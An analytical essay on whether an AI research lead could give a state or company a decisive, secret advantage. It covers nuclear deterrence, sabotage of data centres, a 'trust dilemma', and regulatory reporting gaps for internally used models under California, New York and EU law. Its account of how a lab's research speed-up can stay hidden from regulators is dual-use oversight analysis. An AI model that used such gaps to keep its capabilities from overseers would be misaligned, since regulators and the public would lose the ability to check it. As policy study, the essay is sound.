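A lead can survive a slow build-up. If both sides need two years to turn a design into a weapon and the leader is six months ahead, the leader will be the only one with the weapon for six months. But it may not be able to make many in that time. The early American stockpile of atomic bombs, for example, was small. The leader also has to spend two years building factories that satellites and suppliers can see, so rivals may learn of the programme long before it produces anything.

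Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage harder to get. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that nuclear deterrence limits what even a very advanced country can impose on others. To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike or intercept the surviving missiles. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that AI could make either method reliable. No country could test such an operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them.

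Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, fitting a breakthrough into military doctrine, testing it and changing the bureaucracy around it take far longer than making it. Leaders would have even more reason to test carefully if a mistake could lead to nuclear retaliation.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposite view. Missile defence fails today largely because each dollar spent on missiles forces the defender to spend ten. If AI did most of the design and production work, an interceptor might cost $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, and defence would become affordable. At the current ratio, stopping a $1 million missile costs about $10 million, so automation would have to cut that cost roughly a hundredfold. The leader would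 then have to build the interceptors in large numbers, and a lead of a few months probably isn't long enough for all this.

Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, is more confident, claiming in *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, describes a route that starts with software. It suggests that a country far enough ahead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development and then build up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. If the interference slowed the rival down, the leader would have longer than its original clock-time lead to finish building, so even a short secret lead could matter a great deal. But the rival might recognise the interference as an attack, and it would still have its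 nuclear weapons.

### When rivals suspect a lead

Rivals may also try to stop the leader before it is ready. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state control over the others. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres if those failed.

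Sabotage would affect the leader's pace as well as its safety. Suppose the leader works at five times the normal pace, and its rival, working at the normal pace, would need 12 months to reach the leader's current position. If sabotage stops the leader's research for three months while the rival continues, this lead falls to 9 months. Without the sabotage, it would have grown to 24 months over the same period.

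Secrecy protects a leader from attack only while rivals don't suspect it has a lead. A rival that suspects a lead but can't measure it may assume the worst. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, stresses that national leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. A country might therefore attack to prevent a disarming first strike that was never technically possible. Sarah Kreps similarly argues that the most dangerous period is when countries don't know how far their rivals have got.

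To prevent such attacks, Mueller suggests hiding and hardening AI facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, but also reassuring rivals through transparency. These proposals can conflict. A country could publish its intentions while hiding its buildings, but it can't keep the size of its lead secret and also convince a rival that the lead is small. It could threaten retaliation instead, but that works less well against covert sabotage because the victim may not be able to tell who did it.

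*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, rivals acting rationally to survive have strong reasons to go to war before that country succeeds. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A secret project, or even the suspicion of one, makes it hard for each side to stay confident that the other is holding back.

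These arguments apply mostly to governments. American companies are unlikely to bomb a domestic rival's data centre, and would probably respond by hiring staff, lobbying or going to court. The leader has least to fear if the period of secrecy is short. Working at ten times the normal pace, it might get a year of normal progress ahead in six weeks, before a foreign government had confirmed the reports and agreed on a response.

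### Regulators and internal models

Companies routinely keep models to themselves for weeks or months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it in 2023. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card. A leaked draft revealed the model's existence in late March, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April.

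The time a company holds back a model is therefore an upper limit on how long the model's existence stays secret. The public knew about OpenAI's mathematics model months before anyone could buy it, and Mythos stayed secret for about a month. How much a model speeds up research can stay hidden for longer. METR published its estimate of the speedup at Anthropic in November 2026, a year after the faster period began, although Anthropic had already released some figures itself.

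The table shows how much follower-pace lead a laboratory would gain in several such intervals if it kept the speed-up entirely to itself.

| Interval | At 2 times the pace | At 5 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Mythos Preview, internal use to announcement) | 1.4 months | 5.5 months | 12 months |
| Three months (California's default reporting interval) | 3 months | 12 months | 27 months |
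| Seven months (GPT-4, end of training to release) | 7 months | 28 months | 63 months |
| Nineteen months (New York's RAISE Act, first vote to taking effect) | 19 months | 76 months | 171 months |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they make it available to others. That rule doesn't cover a model that a developer only uses itself. But large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule, and the office keeps them confidential.

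The law defines catastrophic risk by the harm a model could cause in a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A company whose research became five times as fast would have to mention this only if its own assessment linked the speed-up to such a risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, but faster research doesn't count as an incident.

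New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It also calls for large developers to plan for risks from internal use, but it doesn't require them to publish how much AI has sped up their research.

The European Union's rules depend more on whether a company sells the model. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer that signs gives the European Commission a safety report by the time it puts one of the most powerful models on the European market. The AI Act separately requires notice within two weeks once a model reaches, or is certain to reach, a set amount of training computation. It is less clear whether the notice requirement applies to a model the company never intends to sell. An introductory passage in the act suggests that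 purely internal use generally falls outside the rules if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

Officials may also fail to understand what they are told. Bostrom thought authorities could monitor large projects fairly easily, but might miss the danger if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. AI research automation needs so many chips that a government could probably find the laboratory. But the government would need internal records like those METR saw at Anthropic to know how far ahead the laboratory was, and none of these laws requires a company to hand those over routinely.
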